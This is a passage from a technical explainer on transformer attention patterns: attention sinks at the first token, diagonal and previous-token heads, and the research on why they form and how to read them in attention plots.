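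Barbero and colleagues then compared the lengths of the value vectors in this head. BOS had the shortest and the apostrophe had the longest. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of values, a large weight on a very short value adds very little. The head therefore works like an if-else statement, making a large change to the residual stream after an apostrophe and almost none everywhere else. Barbero and colleagues call the second case an approximate "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

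On a text with few apostrophes, this head would easily pass any threshold for a sink head. The label would be accurate for most rows of the pattern, but not for the only rows in which the head does much.

Gu and colleagues tested the no-op idea by training models with an alternative place to send attention. They gave each head an extra learned key whose value was zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. These models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and the sink moved from the first token to the extra key. When they gave the extra key a fixed value vector and made that vector longer, the sink moved back to the first token. Their explanation is that the rest of the model has difficulty cancelling out a large fixed vector. Adding extra values without extra keys had no effect on the sink. These results are good evidence for the no-op account, because the sink forms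 where attention changes the head's output least.

### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many idle heads benefits a network by preventing "over-mixing". Each head adds a weighted average of other tokens' values to each token. If all heads did this at full strength through dozens of layers, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike until the model lost the differences between them.

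To make this precise, they ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. They derive an upper limit, which has roughly this form:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path runs from token $i$ to token $j$ through the layers, and each factor $\bar{A}$ sums the heads' attention weights for one step, with an allowance for the residual connection. When most attention goes to BOS, the weights between other tokens are small, so the product of many of them is tiny. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change where heads attend.

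Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed BOS from the prompt, and the attention patterns became smoother. A head could also avoid mixing by having each token attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues compare this alternative with sinks.

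Another experiment from the same paper shows a weakness in the Gemma test. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without BOS, then measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads that are sinks. Each training sample packed several documents together, and in the last three rows of this table, tokens could attend only within their own document.

| Use of BOS in training | BOS in front at test time | Sink rate | Loss |
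|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 65% | 2.70 |
| Always first in the sample | Yes | 91% | 2.69 |
| Always first in the sample | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None (documents separate) | No | 28% | 2.67 |
| Before each document (documents separate) | Yes | 83% | 2.67 |
| Before each document (documents separate) | No | 50% | 2.68 |

A sink forms even if the model never sees BOS in training. But a model trained with BOS always first depends on it so heavily that removing it raises the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and the model barely works. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS in the same way, the wider spread of the change after BOS is removed could be a symptom of a broken model as much as evidence of what sinks normally do.

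The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, or about 12,600 of its 16,128 heads. The paper's introduction describes this result as almost 80% of the attention going to BOS, but the measurement it points to is a share of heads. In small models trained on the same number of tokens, sinks were almost absent with 128-token training texts and much more common with longer ones.

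Specialised heads could also explain the trend with size. A model with sixteen times as many heads has room for more of them, like the apostrophe head, and they would be idle most of the time. This explanation is compatible with the over-mixing account, since it describes what a sink does for a head, while the over-mixing account describes what idle heads do for the network.

Two other results suggest that the sum-to-1 constraint only partly explains first-token sinks. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) changed only the training objective of a model with about a million parameters, and almost all of the sink disappeared. The constraint was still there, so it does not produce a sink by itself. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports a first-token sink that grows with depth in Mamba, which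 doesn't use softmax attention. The paper attributes this sink to the first token attracting the others as they pass through the layers.

### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to particular parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector $b_Q$ to every query, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$. The dot product of a query and a key then has two parts:

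$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

(GPT-2 also adds a bias to the keys, but this only adds a constant to each row of scores, so it doesn't affect the attention weights.) The second part is the same for every query token, so if it is large for some key token, every row has a high score in that column. In most heads of the deeper layers, it is much larger for the first token than for any other.

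The large value arises in three steps:

1. GPT-2 adds the position vector $p_1$ to the first token's embedding.
2. The first layer's feed-forward network turns $p_1$ into a vector with extreme values in three of its 768 entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. In later layers, the key matrices combined with the query bias give especially large weight to those three entries. The resulting key points in a similar direction to the query bias, whereas the keys produced from other position vectors point away from it.

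Extreme entries like these are called massive activations. They occur in many models, usually at the tokens that act as sinks, and can be thousands of times larger than other entries in the residual stream.

To check that these steps cause the sink, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model in nine ways. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured the mean weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. Uniform attention would give a mean weight of 0.034.

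| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the BOS embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point in the model | 0.557 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
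| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Changing the first token has almost no effect on the sink, but replacing that token's position vector removes the sink entirely. The two swaps, made after the first feed-forward network, show that later layers respond to what that network computes from the position vector, not to the vector itself. The random columns serve as a control and confirm that the three extreme entries are special.

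Other evidence is weaker. Skipping every feed-forward network disrupts the whole model, so we learn little from it about the first network in particular. Removing the query bias leaves almost half of the sink, so something else must contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they explain how the sink arises but not why it is useful.

This mechanism also does not carry over to other models. Many models have no query bias, and sinks also form in transformers without feed-forward networks and in transformers without position encodings. Models evidently learn to form sinks in different ways, depending on which components they have.

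### When position matters and when the token does

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that token identity matters a lot in newer models. They swapped BOS with the token at position 16 and measured the sink rate at both positions, using a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Position 1, before | Position 1, after | Position 16, before | Position 16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
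| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 0% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 0% | 64% |

In all three models, BOS still attracts attention when it is moved to the middle of the text. In the two Llama models, the ordinary word that takes its place at the start also becomes a sink, but in Mistral this happens in far fewer heads.

Differences in how the models represent position and how their developers used BOS in training probably explain much of the contrast with GPT-2. GPT-2 was trained without a BOS token in front, so the starts of its training texts had only the first position vector in common. Llama and Mistral use RoPE, which adds no position vectors to the residual stream, but their tokenizers put BOS in front, and its embedding is always the same. That makes BOS a reliable signal, and Barbero and colleagues' training runs show how completely a model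 can come to depend on it. Xiao and colleagues point out that many of Llama 2's training samples began with some other token. This fits with its sink at position 1 remaining almost intact after the swap.

This leaves the question of how a RoPE model can recognise an ordinary word as the first one. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, and the sink hardly weakened in any of five models. The model may use the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. When they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, in text without a BOS token, the sink rate there rose from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral.

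Kiya and colleagues suggest that the important difference between the first token and later ones is in the head's output. For most tokens the output is a blend of several values, but for the first token it is a single value. To test this without altering any attention weights, they used texts made of one token repeated 64 times, so that all the values are the same and blending them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position of such a text. When the researchers inserted a different token near the start, the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, but in Mistral and Pythia the result depended on which tokens were used. Unmixed values therefore seem to be one trigger for a sink, alongside BOS itself.

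### Is anything stored in a sink?

If a sink is only a place to send unwanted attention, it shouldn't carry any information about the text. In an ordinary causal model, BOS is almost guaranteed to carry none, because its vector is the same for every text.

The first token's short value vector makes its contribution to a head's output small, but not zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sink as an implicit bias, because it adds nearly the same vector to the output whatever the query and the text. This nearly constant vector can still be useful to later layers, as a neural network's bias terms are.

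The guarantee also applies only to BOS. When a text has no BOS, the sink is usually its first word, and the value that heads copy from it depends on that word. A sink in the middle of a text, such as a line break, can attend to everything before it and could hold a summary of it. Rizwan and colleagues contrast two interpretations from earlier research: the sink as a null position, which heads attend to when no token is relevant, and as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. Either would produce the same bright column in an attention plot, so the plot can't distinguish them.

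Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, cite research suggesting that sinks can carry information about the whole input, and they tested what happens when BOS is made to do so. In one layer, while the model processed the prompt, they lifted the causal mask for BOS alone so it could attend to the entire prompt. In unmodified models, the BOS vector was nearly identical for all inputs. After the change, they could use it to identify which of 500 inputs it came from up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

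The models also used the information. On four text benchmarks, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 56.2% to 60.9% with the same style of prompt. The sink weakened by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B as attention moved to other parts of the prompt. The experiment shows that later tokens can read information from BOS if someone puts it there, but it is not evidence that BOS holds any in a standard model, where the mask prevents it.

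### Models with weaker sinks

If heads use sinks because they can't attend to nothing, giving them another way to stay idle should weaken the sinks. Developers have tried two main ways of doing this.

The first is to add a gate to each head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the weighted sum of values by a vector $g_i$ before it reaches $W_O$:

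$$h_i = W_O \Big( g_i \odot \sum_j A_{ij} v_j \Big) \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. In experiments, gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, that share fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better. In the last layer, their averaged attention maps concentrated more on individual tokens within the text.

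Gating makes attention patterns look more informative, but it also removes a clue, the bright first column that often indicates an idle head in an ordinary model. With gating, an idle head can have bright squares anywhere, because the gate suppresses its output afterwards. Readers therefore need a plot of the gate values beside the plot of attention weights.

The effect may depend on scale. When Rizwan and colleagues added similar gates to a model with about a million parameters, they did not see the reduction that Qiu and colleagues reported. They also found that sinks and massive activations could change independently. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues used one gate for all heads, massive activations shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Kimi K3 uses gating in its global attention layers, but its technical report gives benchmark scores and no measurements of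 sinks.

The second approach changes the softmax itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the denominator for each head, written here as $b$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the head's output. In the worked example from the first section, "herself" had scores of 1, 3, 0 and 0, and its weights were 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.04. With $b = 3$, the weights would be 0.06, 0.45, 0.02 and 0.02. These sum to 0.55, and the extra term takes the other 0.45. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that gpt-oss does not rescale the remaining weights. In these models, a row can therefore be dark from end to end, which means that the head is idle for that token.

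Even so, the first column doesn't disappear. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found BOS sinks in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers. Their strength varies from one layer to the next, probably because gpt-oss alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens, a window that soon excludes BOS. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the same kind of term in a 10-billion-parameter model. The term absorbed most of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token remained the sink in others. The developers left the term out of their final design because it brought no consistent improvement.

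*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that the sink persists because the extra term in gpt-oss has no value vector, so the model still needs BOS to supply a constant bias. But Gu and colleagues' extra key replaced the first-token sink even though its value was zero. It may matter more that the score of their key depends on the query, so a head can attend to it strongly for some tokens and weakly for others, while the gpt-oss term is one fixed number per head.

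### Reading a bright first column

In an ordinary causal model, a bright first column usually means that the head is adding little from the rest of the text to the query tokens that attend there. It is not evidence that the first word is important to the meaning, or that the head is useless. The head may respond to something that this text doesn't contain, so it's worth trying other texts before dismissing it.

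Hiding the first column makes it easier to see which other tokens a head connects. Vig and Belinkov treated the remaining weights in two ways. To measure how much attention went to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, they left the weights unchanged, so a token that gave 97% of its attention to the sink had little influence on the result. To measure how spread out the attention was, they rescaled each row to sum to 1, but excluded tokens that gave the sink more than 90% of their attention. Without that exclusion, rescaling would multiply a leftover 3% by about 33 and make negligible weights look like a real pattern.

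The column is best hidden only in the plot, because deleting the first token from the model's input or memory changes the computation, as the jump in perplexity to 5,158 shows. If the text has no BOS token, the hidden column belongs to a real word, which a head might attend to for its meaning.

The first-token column is worth keeping in an attention plot that is used to find out when a head becomes active. In the apostrophe head, this column is bright except at the tokens that follow an apostrophe, and those gaps are the best guide to what the head does.

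## What does a head do when each token attends only to itself?

A head can also keep tokens from mixing by having each one attend to itself, which produces a bright diagonal. Such a head is called a diagonal head or current-token head. The broader term "self-attention" means only that the queries and keys come from the same text, unlike in the early translation network, where French words attended to English ones. Every head in a GPT-style model performs self-attention, but only some are diagonal heads.

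Yeh and colleagues call this pattern "look at self". Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, call it a "diagonal sink", although it has nothing to do with the first token. In their work on traffic forecasting, they treat self-copying as a fault and discourage it by subtracting 0.1 from each time step's score for itself. The pattern can also look different depending on the display. In BertViz's model view, lines join each word to its own copy, so a diagonal head appears as horizontal stripes. Vig and Belinkov saw these stripes in several first-layer heads of GPT-2 small.

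### One matrix, applied to each token separately

If each token gives itself a weight of 1, the sum in the head's output has only one term left:

$$h_i = W_O W_V\, x_i$$

The head moves no information between tokens, but it can still change the residual stream at every position. Ignoring layer normalization, it changes the residual stream at position $i$ from $x_i$ to $(I + W_O W_V)\,x_i$.

In the worked example from the first section, the head added (0, 0, 0.93, 1.66) to "herself", most of it from the value at "Mary". With a diagonal pattern and the same values, it would add (0, 0, 0, 1) to "herself", (0, 0, 1, 2) to "Mary" and (0, 0, 3, 0) to "saw". Later layers could no longer use this head's output to tell who "herself" refers to.

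A head in which each token attends only to itself acts like a small linear layer. In GPT-2 small, the head's value vectors have 64 entries and the residual stream has 768, so the head can write to at most 64 independent directions. The feed-forward network in the same layer also works on each token separately, but it has 3,072 neurons and can make nonlinear changes.

Such a head might delete information. If its OV matrix multiplies some direction by −1, adding the head's output removes that direction from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, mention heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, so they reverse some directions. They suggest that these heads may clear space for later layers, perhaps only for certain tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, and an attention plot would look the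 same whether the head added or deleted information.

The residual stream already carries each token's vector forward, so diagonal attention may be partly redundant. In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) let a BERT model learn which entries of the attention table mattered most, and the diagonal ranked last. Without diagonal attention, BERT averaged 80.3% on the test set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary version and 79.4% for one with randomly dropped entries. BERT can therefore do without the diagonal, but diagonal heads may still affect the output of models that have them.

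Restricting a token's attention to itself has a much larger effect when every head does it at once. Kiya and colleagues did this to turn mid-text tokens into sinks in the experiment described earlier, and making the change only in early layers produced most of the effect.

### How common diagonal heads are

Súkeník and colleagues counted the heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. The last column below gives approximate numbers of heads, calculated from their percentages.

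| Model | Diagonal heads | Total heads | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 6% | 384 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 1,024 | 6 |
| Gemma 7B | 9.5% | 448 | 43 |

The figure for Llama is tiny partly because nearly all its heads are sink heads. More than one in ten of the others are diagonal. A head can count as diagonal with 60% of its attention on other tokens, so these counts include many heads that move information between tokens.

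### Hard and soft switches

Súkeník and colleagues describe both sinks and diagonals as ways for a head to switch off for some tokens while staying active for others. With a hard switch, the head's output for a token is exactly zero. With a soft switch, the token receives nothing from other tokens, but the head may still add something computed from the token itself. A sink whose value is zero gives a hard switch, and a diagonal usually gives only a soft one.

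There are two other conceivable ways to get an output of zero. A token could attend to several tokens whose values cancel out, or attend to itself and have a value of zero. Súkeník and colleagues prove that neither is possible in an optimally trained head under these conditions:

- BOS contributes nothing to the output when a token attends to it.
- The head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs, so the OV matrix loses no information.
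- In every text, the token vectors are either linearly independent or all on the same side of some plane through the origin.

Under the second condition, only BOS can have a value of zero. The third rules out cancellation, because attention weights are never negative and sum to 1. A weighted average of vectors on one side of a plane through the origin stays on that side, so it can't be zero. A weighted average of linearly independent vectors can't be zero either.

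Súkeník and colleagues report that the conditions hold in pretrained models, but the evidence for the second one is limited. They measured it only on texts with as many tokens as a value has entries. Over longer texts, token vectors can span more dimensions than a value has entries, and the OV matrix has to lose some of them. A token's value could then be close to zero, and the head would add almost nothing when that token attends to itself.

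Heads that fit the theory are still common. By the 60% threshold described earlier, 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Gemma 7B combine a sink with a previous-token line. These heads seem to copy from the previous token in some cases and attend to the sink in others.

A change to the architecture can turn the diagonal into a hard switch. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, found that in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tokens gave themselves fairly high weights and head outputs tended to resemble the token's own value, especially in later layers. Zhai considered this a waste, since the feed-forward network can process the token by itself, and removed the part of the output that points along that value:

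$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i \qquad\text{where}\qquad y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

If the pattern is purely diagonal, $y_i = v_i$ and the output $z_i$ is zero. Zhai points out that the diagonal can then serve as an implicit sink. The change raised average scores on eight benchmarks by 0.26 percentage points in the smallest model tested and by 1.36 in the largest (2.7 billion parameters). *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, describes a version that removes only a learned fraction of the component along $v_i$. A bright diagonal in such a model can mean the head is adding little or nothing, whereas in an ordinary model it means the head is applying its OV matrix to each token.

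### Do sparse patterns keep tokens distinct?

Súkeník and colleagues call the over-mixing described in the previous section "oversmoothing" and point out that a soft switch is enough to prevent it. A network whose heads were all purely diagonal would process every token separately, with no mixing.

They also asked whether denser attention really makes tokens more alike, since the residual connection and the OV matrix could counteract the mixing. Their model blends a diagonal pattern with a uniform one:

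$$A(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda U$$

Here $I$ is the purely diagonal pattern, $U$ is uniform causal attention, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. After the head adds its output, the approximate average cosine similarity between token vectors rises with $\lambda$ if the OV matrix tends to preserve the direction of the differences between tokens. It falls if the matrix reverses those differences strongly enough.

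In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, roughly half of the heads met the condition for rising similarity and few met the condition for falling similarity. Replacing the learned patterns with uniform ones made the vectors noticeably more alike, though the effect was smaller in GPT2-XL. So sparse attention usually keeps tokens distinct in these models, but the theory makes no prediction for a large share of their heads.

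### Why a sink can be cheaper than a diagonal

Both patterns prevent mixing, but sinks are more common. Súkeník and colleagues argue that this is because a sink needs smaller weights in the query and key matrices. Developers usually train models with a penalty on large weights, which gives sinks an advantage.

They start with a text of $T+1$ tokens, including BOS, whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Using these vectors as the coordinate axes, the matrices $W_Q^\top W_K$ for the two patterns are

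$$\text{Sink: } \kappa \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ 1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Diagonal: } \kappa \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$\kappa$ is the gap between the intended key's score and all the other scores. The penalty is the nuclear norm of $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions. The smallest possible sum of squared entries in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that gives the same product is twice this norm.

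The sink matrix has a single nonzero singular value, $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$, because every query matches the same key. In the diagonal matrix each query matches a different key, so there are $T+1$ singular values of $\kappa$, which sum to $\kappa(T+1)$.

For the last token to give the intended key a weight of 0.9, $\kappa$ must equal $\ln(9T)$. (This leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which would affect both patterns equally.) The costs are then:

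| Tokens | Gap $\kappa$ | Sink | Diagonal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 | 20 | 78 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 10.5 | 673 | about 43,000 | 64 |

The second row is hypothetical. If a head's queries have 128 entries, its query-key matrix has at most 128 nonzero singular values, so the head cannot match 4,096 unrelated vectors to themselves in this way. Real diagonal heads must rely on token vectors sharing directions, and what the matching requires then depends on how the vectors share them.

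This calculation ignores one advantage of the diagonal. The diagonal adds $W_O W_V x_i$ to the token, and if later layers need that update, the feed-forward network doesn't have to produce it. If the update isn't useful, the sink is clearly better, so Súkeník and colleagues concentrate on cases where the update is useful.

### Toy models and the limits of the theory

In the first toy task, some tokens must double their own vector, and the others must add the previous token's vector to their own. The head does the doubling in the diagonal solution, while in the sink solution the doubling tokens attend to BOS and the feed-forward network doubles their vectors.

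The diagonal needs large scores here because of position. When two identical tokens are next to each other, the head must favour the second if they are doubling tokens and the first if they are copying tokens. The proof shows that doing both at every position forces part of the score to rise by at least a fixed amount with each token. With suitable position vectors, the scores needed grow in proportion to $T$ for the diagonal, but no faster than $\log T$ for the sink.

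Súkeník and colleagues trained single transformer blocks on this task and added up their squared weights. They estimated how the cost grew with text length:

| Text length | Sink | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | $T^{0.85}$ | $T^{1.87}$ |
| Over 100 tokens | $T^{0.09}$ | $T^{0.94}$ |

At the longer lengths, doubling the text raises the sink's cost by about 6% and nearly doubles the diagonal's.

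In their second task, certain tokens must collect the content of a whole group of other tokens that are similar to one another, as the last piece of a word might gather the earlier pieces. A group member can attend to itself only if it is distinguishable from the other members, which is hard when they differ only slightly. Attending to BOS only requires it to be recognisable as a token that should not collect content. In trained blocks, the diagonal became harder to implement as the members became more similar, while the sink did not.

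These results cover one block with one head, but a real model can divide the work among many. The proofs also assume that each token attends entirely to its intended targets and that position vectors are added to the input. With RoPE, scores depend on distance, which may let a head favour each token's own position without a score that keeps rising. Súkeník and colleagues sketch an extension to RoPE but leave a full comparison for future work. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B both use RoPE, but Gemma's share of diagonal heads is about sixteen times as large, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

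### Heads that only look diagonal

A head that attends to every copy of the current token also produces a diagonal if the text has no repeated tokens, because the only copy is the token itself. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, a blog post, identifies three of these duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. One of them spreads its attention roughly evenly over identical tokens, so a token with one earlier copy gives about half its attention to that copy and half to itself.

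Repeated text distinguishes a true diagonal head from a duplicate-token head. If 50 different tokens are followed by the same 50 in the same order, each token in the second half still attends to itself with a weight of 1 in a true diagonal head. In a duplicate-token head that splits attention evenly, each of these tokens gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to its copy 50 places back, which appears as a second line parallel to the diagonal.

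The average diagonal score may not distinguish a duplicate-token head from a true diagonal head. Over the whole text, the duplicate-token head scores 0.75, well above a 40% threshold, because its pattern is still perfectly diagonal in the first half. Better tests are to score the second half alone or to measure the mean weight at offset 50, which is 0.5 for this head and 0 for a true diagonal head. Another of the three heads in GPT-2 small attends mainly to nearby copies, so a text with shorter gaps between repeats is also worth trying.

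TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.head_detector` module can search for duplicate-token heads, with an option to ignore attention from each token to itself. With that option on, a head that puts 98% of its attention on the diagonal has only 2% left to score, so the result needs to be read alongside the diagonal score.

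## How does a head attend a fixed distance back?

A bright line parallel to the diagonal means that each token attends to the token a fixed number of places before it. That number is the offset, and heads with this pattern are called offset heads. The most common kind is the previous-token head, which has an offset of 1.

The line can be sharp or faint. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other fixed distance, but only L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from 0) attends almost entirely to the previous token. Oskin found that in Mistral-7B, 8.1% of the attention that doesn't go to sinks goes to the previous token, 7.2% goes to the current token, and 18.1% goes to the tokens two to eight places back combined.

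### Why later layers need the previous token

When a token enters the model, its vector contains nothing about its neighbours. If the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", the vector for "alph" doesn't record that "R" came before it. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. A later head can then select tokens because they follow "R", which it couldn't do before, because a query can only match what is in a key token's own vector. Induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text, depend on this.

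*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) looks for such connections in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each pair of heads, it measures the alignment between the directions one head writes to and the directions the other reads from when it forms its keys. L4H11 ranks first as a source for all five induction heads. This measurement shows which heads could communicate, but not how much they do on a given text.

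Intervening on L4H11 gives more direct evidence. When GPT-2 small is about to copy a word from earlier in a prompt, redirecting L4H11's attention can make the model copy a different word. But this works well only if the head's output is also doubled, probably because previous-token heads in earlier layers supply some of the same information.

Previous-token attention seems to contribute little to predictions by itself. Oskin took the 16 heads in Mistral-7B with the most previous-token attention and converted their attention into simple prediction rules, such as "predict the token after the one attended to". Adding these rules to a basic word-based forecaster hardly improved its agreement with the model. The test covered only two kinds of rule, but the result is what we would expect if these heads mainly gather information for later layers.

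### Position vectors on a helix

In GPT-2, one term of the attention score depends only on the two tokens' position vectors, $p_i$ and $p_j$. For a previous-token head, this term should be largest when $j = i - 1$, whatever $i$ is. The position vectors form a shape that lets one rule work for nearly all of the model's 1,024 positions, so the model doesn't need to learn each one separately.

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional position vectors vary most. These directions account for about 90% of the variance. Plotted along them, the vectors form a helix, with neighbouring positions next to each other on the curve. The same shape appeared clearly in all of the nine GPT-2 models examined except GPT2-XL.

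One reader of Yedidia's post suggested why this is useful. Moving back a fixed number of places along a helix is the same rotation everywhere, plus a small shift along the axis. If the shift is ignored and the helix turns by an angle $\omega$ per position, a QK circuit that rotates each position vector back by $\Delta$ steps gives

$$p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j \;\propto\; \cos\big(\omega(i - j - \Delta)\big)$$

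The attention score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ is largest when $j = i - \Delta$, and the same QK matrix works at every position. With $\Delta = 1$, the QK circuit maps each position to the one before it.

This method's weakness is that a cosine is almost flat near its peak. If one turn of the helix took 400 positions, the previous token's score would exceed its neighbours' scores by only about 0.012% of the wave's height. The wave would need a height of about 18,000 to give the previous token nine times the weight of the token before it.

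### Separating position from content

In the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell tested how far position vectors explain two heads in the first layer of a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Farrell ran the model on random tokens with only the position vectors, with only the token vectors, and with both.

Given only position vectors, the previous-token head put essentially all its attention one place back. Given only token vectors, it put all its attention on BOS. Given both, it divided most of its attention between the previous token and BOS, and put about 0.07 each on the current token and the token two places back. Layer normalization is one likely reason for the blurring, because it rescales the combined vector and so shrinks the position part once token vectors are present. Running the model on position vectors alone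 may therefore exaggerate how sharply the head can pick out a position in normal use.

The other head mostly attends two places back. With position vectors alone, it gave a weight of 0.59 to the token two places back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three places back. With token vectors added, it behaved more like a weighted average of about the last five tokens. An offset head can therefore produce a broad band instead of a thin line.

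Position and content also combine neatly in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Because softmax turns sums of scores into products, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* can write each weight as a position factor times a content factor, divided by the total for the row:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\, f_{ij}}{\sum_m p_{im}\, f_{im}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the position factor (not a position vector) and $f_{ij}$ is the content factor. If the position factor is eight times as large for the previous token as for the token two back, but the content factor is four times as large for the token two back, the previous token gets twice as much attention. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that the position factors look much the same from every query position. They favour nearby tokens in some first-layer heads, decline slowly with distance in others, and are close to uniform in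 still others.

### Position vectors are not the whole answer

In the later layers of GPT-2 small, previous-token heads don't need precise position vectors. The patterns of the main previous-token heads barely change when every ten neighbouring positions share one averaged vector, so these heads must get their fine-grained position information from somewhere else.

The causal mask can supply information about position. Some early heads attend almost evenly to all the tokens they can see, and since each position can see one more token than the last, the output of these heads depends on position. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the diagonal line in L4H11's attention pattern, even with the position vectors intact.

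Earlier heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 also avoid the flat top of the wave. Near the query token, their scores rise steadily towards later positions, as on the steep side of a wave. The mask removes everything after the query token, and the head gives a low score to the query token and any tokens that match it, so the previous token usually has the highest remaining score. In the example of a helix with 400 positions per turn, a wave height of about 140, instead of 18,000, would be enough to give the previous token nine times the weight of the one before it.

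With this method, when the same token occurs twice in a row, the previous token also gets a low score because it matches the current one. A gap in the line at a repeated word may therefore result from how the head finds the previous token rather than from the word's meaning.

In a plot of scores before softmax, L4H11 already has a bright line at offset 1, whereas the earlier heads have a dark line on the diagonal. L4H11 seems to combine signals that the earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Blurring the position information just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, but blurring it just before L4H11 has little effect on L4H11's pattern.

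Wang found that heads in layers 1 and 2 read from the position vectors more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads avoid them. This fits the evidence on L4H11. It is less obvious why most heads in layer 0 avoid them, since some of those heads clearly attend more to nearby tokens.

### How RoPE can favour one distance

Models with RoPE have no position vectors to match, but rotating the queries and keys can produce an offset line even if every token has the same query and the same key before rotation.

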